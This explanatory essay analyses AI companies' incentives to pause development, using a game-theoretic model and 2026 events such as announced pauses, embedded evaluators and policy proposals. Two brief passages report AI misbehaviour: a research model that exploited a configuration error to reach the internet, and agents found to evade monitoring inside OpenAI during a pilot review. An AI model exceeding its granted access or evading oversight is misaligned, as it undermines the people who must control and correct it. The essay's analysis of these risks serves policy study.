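A company that stops developing AI removes the danger of its own next model but not of a rival's. If the risk of catastrophe depends on the most advanced system anywhere, and a rival is about to build that system, one company's caution may reduce the total risk very little. It may even increase the risk if the rival is less careful. How cautious a company should be therefore depends partly on what it expects other companies to do.

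At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and work out when companies that would like to stop together will do so.

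### A race towards a shared danger

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The risk at any moment depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

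Each firm continues development, whatever its rival does, as long as doing so would raise its profits at a rate higher than the hazard rate. Once the hazard rate is higher, the firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology makes the market larger and also wins a firm a larger share of it. When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from the larger market and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after

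ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5 years

Neither firm goes beyond this point. If one stops there, the other sees this and stops too, because further progress is no longer worth the danger, even if it would put that firm ahead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this is the latest stopping point in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own. The technology also always advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival stayed at the starting point, which here takes about 1.9 years. Fiercer competition raises the upper limit, which would be 4.7 years if market share mattered twice as much.

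But a predictable stopping point can come far too late. With these numbers, the disaster has a 78% chance of happening within the first 3.5 years and a 44% chance of happening within the first 1.9. The numbers are illustrative, but because the firms count only their own lost profits, they would stop too late for society in any version where the disaster also harms other people.

### When a stop takes time to notice

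If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice for a while, the rival keeps racing. The danger continues, and the firm that stopped loses profits as its rival moves ahead.

Suppose the hazard is already high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. In an invented example that meets Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.4. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so a disaster would arrive after a year on average, and the firms discount future profits at 0.5 a year. The table gives the value of each outcome to a firm, in years of its present profits.

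| Outcome | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1 / 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Both race until disaster | 1 / (0.5 + 1 − 0.8 + 0.4) | 0.91 |
| This firm stops and its rival never does | 1 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.4) | 0.53 |

Both firms would be much better off if they stopped together. But if a rival takes 18 months on average to notice a stop, stopping first is worth only 0.91, the same as racing until disaster. If the rival takes any longer, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because neither firm can gain by stopping alone.

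More generally, let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, *λ* the hazard rate and *r* the discount rate. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium when firms take longer than (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*) on average to notice that the other firm has stopped. Stopping is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous, because the firms have less to gain by racing.

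When detection is faster than this, both firms in the example eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue for a while after both want to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, this extra development is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

### Why faster detection can backfire

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is willing to stop. Suppose instead that each thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is willing to stop and a 40% chance that its rival will race forever, whatever it sees.

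Two willing firms could both stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. The table shows what a firm can expect from each choice in the same example. In the second and third columns, a willing rival stops at the agreed moment. In the fourth, it waits until it sees the firm stop.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop at the agreed moment | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race until disaster |
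|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

When a firm takes two years to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping at the agreed moment is best, because waiting for proof would expose the firm to the danger for too long. When detection takes one year, waiting for proof is slightly better, so both firms wait and neither ever sees the other stop. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so both race until disaster in every equilibrium. When detection takes six months, stopping first is better than racing, so both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

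In this example, faster detection therefore does harm if it shortens the delay to between about eight and 14 months, but helps if it shortens the delay to less than about eight. The chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 47% when detection takes six months, and at most 8% when it takes one month.

This happens only if each firm's estimate of the chance that the other is willing to stop falls within a certain range. That range is 51% to 65% with the numbers above, and only about 7% to 12% with the numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's own illustration. If trust is below a certain level, 26% in the invented example, even instant detection wouldn't prevent a race to disaster.

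A modest improvement in monitoring might make things worse, so the practical lesson is to make detection very fast or to build trust at the same time. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a sign of stopping is always true and that a stop is permanent, and they leave restarts to future work. Real companies can announce a pause and resume later, so a rival needs to know whether they are still paused as well as whether they ever stopped.

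### Whether to stop first

One argument against stopping alone is that a less careful developer would take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks a careful company near the front can improve its rivals' safety practices. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

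Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example without leading, though a weaker one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi cites this as a reason to doubt the strategy of staying ahead. thezvi thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay in front, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

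Restraint can give rivals a reason to hold back too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the pause is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to it.

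This disagreement depends on how likely rivals are to follow a pause and how likely the pause is to lose the lead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in the lead, 30% if a careless one takes over, and 5% if everyone slows down. If the careful company is certain to lose its lead by stopping when rivals don't, stopping reduces the risk only if the chance that rivals follow is above 80%. If a shorter pause would lose the lead only half the time, that chance has to be above about 67%. A pause short enough to be certain of keeping the lead reduces the risk even if rivals are unlikely to follow.

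A company should therefore start with restraint that gives up little of its lead and is easy for rivals to see. It can do more if they respond. But rivals who see almost no danger may not want a joint pause. The online discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes such a case. If each side expects to gain more by winning than it would lose by losing, and both think the chance of doom is very low, both prefer racing to pausing together. Better monitoring doesn't help then, because neither side wants the pause.

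*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an advantage from being first can make companies deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait, less out of caution than to learn from the risky experiments its rivals run, and if every company waits for this reason, none of them learns anything.

### What rivals could see of the 2026 pauses

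In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could rewrite the pledge because outsiders had no way to enforce it. The change gave rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to stop first, though Anthropic may have been more honest in the new policy about what it would do.

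The companies did pause some work that summer, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. When OpenAI published this on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the company did not pause all research, training or products. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

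Rivals learned about these pauses from the companies themselves, and OpenAI mentioned no outside check of its pause. Nobody could have forced either company to stay paused. The safeguards OpenAI added also put it at some disadvantage against a less careful rival, because monitoring its models took, by its own estimate, about 20% as much computing power as running them.

OpenAI's September pause shows why restarts matter. OpenAI paused training on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the pause a week later. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes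 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The restart therefore stayed undisclosed for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. A rival that had stopped in response and trusted OpenAI's public statements would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained its models. Such a delay can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that stops never resumes. If companies expect restarts to be disclosed late, they have less reason to believe that an announced pause is still in force.

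Outsiders could more easily see that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never went on sale. But Fudenberg and Koh attribute the danger to developing technology, and a company can keep using an unreleased model to do research or build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Holding back a release protects the public from what users might do with the model, but is poor evidence that the race has slowed.

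### Anthropic's winter delay

Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

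He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth of a 12-month lead over Chinese models. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks, since it continued smaller-scale research (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Rivals may find these reassignments more convincing than a change of date, because they are hard to undo.

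The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins, so outsiders cannot check whether training is delayed. Anthropic alone will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to continue.

There is some evidence apart from Amodei's essay, though it comes from the same company. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month. The delay is more likely to be real because companies can face legal consequences for false statements in such a filing, but the filing doesn't give rivals a way to find out quickly when the delay ends.

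Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make future models more capable, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The difference suggests that a company may do much less alone than it would like everyone to do. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as each. A rival would need to see how Anthropic's researchers use the model to know whether they were following the rule.

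### Outside evaluators and government agreements

Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have, democratic governments and industry would work together to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

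Embedded evaluators are the most promising of the year's voluntary measures for making a stop observable. Someone with an employee's access could see whether a training run had started and whether a waiting period was being kept. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Rivals benefit only if the evaluators can promptly report what they see. METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to avoid monitoring inside OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in 2026, but the findings came out only on 22 October. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. Embedded evaluators also don't make a promise enforceable if they can't order a halt.

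On 29 September, six leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Auditors could help reveal whether companies keep their promises, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that believed it was losing the race could break its promises without a legal penalty.

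The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel might help one government understand an accident in the other country, but an accident report would not show whether a laboratory has stopped training. The dialogue could eventually lead to an agreement on inspections. Neither has yet made it possible to observe or enforce a stop in training.

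The AI Futures Project had proposed something much stronger in July. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants the major powers, including the United States and China, to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown". Companies would reveal everything about their work except the model weights, so that outsiders could check it. This would deal directly with slow detection, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it could also make stopping first safer. But it is only a proposal, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that the intended audience would probably not listen.

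In his November essay, Amodei also proposes American legislation, because he thinks only a law can make most companies comply. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new model, accept outside audits and embedded evaluators, and stay within limits on recursive self-improvement. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Either proposal might let regulators enforce restraint within the United States, if it became law and they could measure what it limited.

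Lifland thinks this would still fall short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", but Lifland expects that making them that small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a law that binds only American companies could provide a small part of that time before China caught up, and the rest would require an agreement that each country could check.
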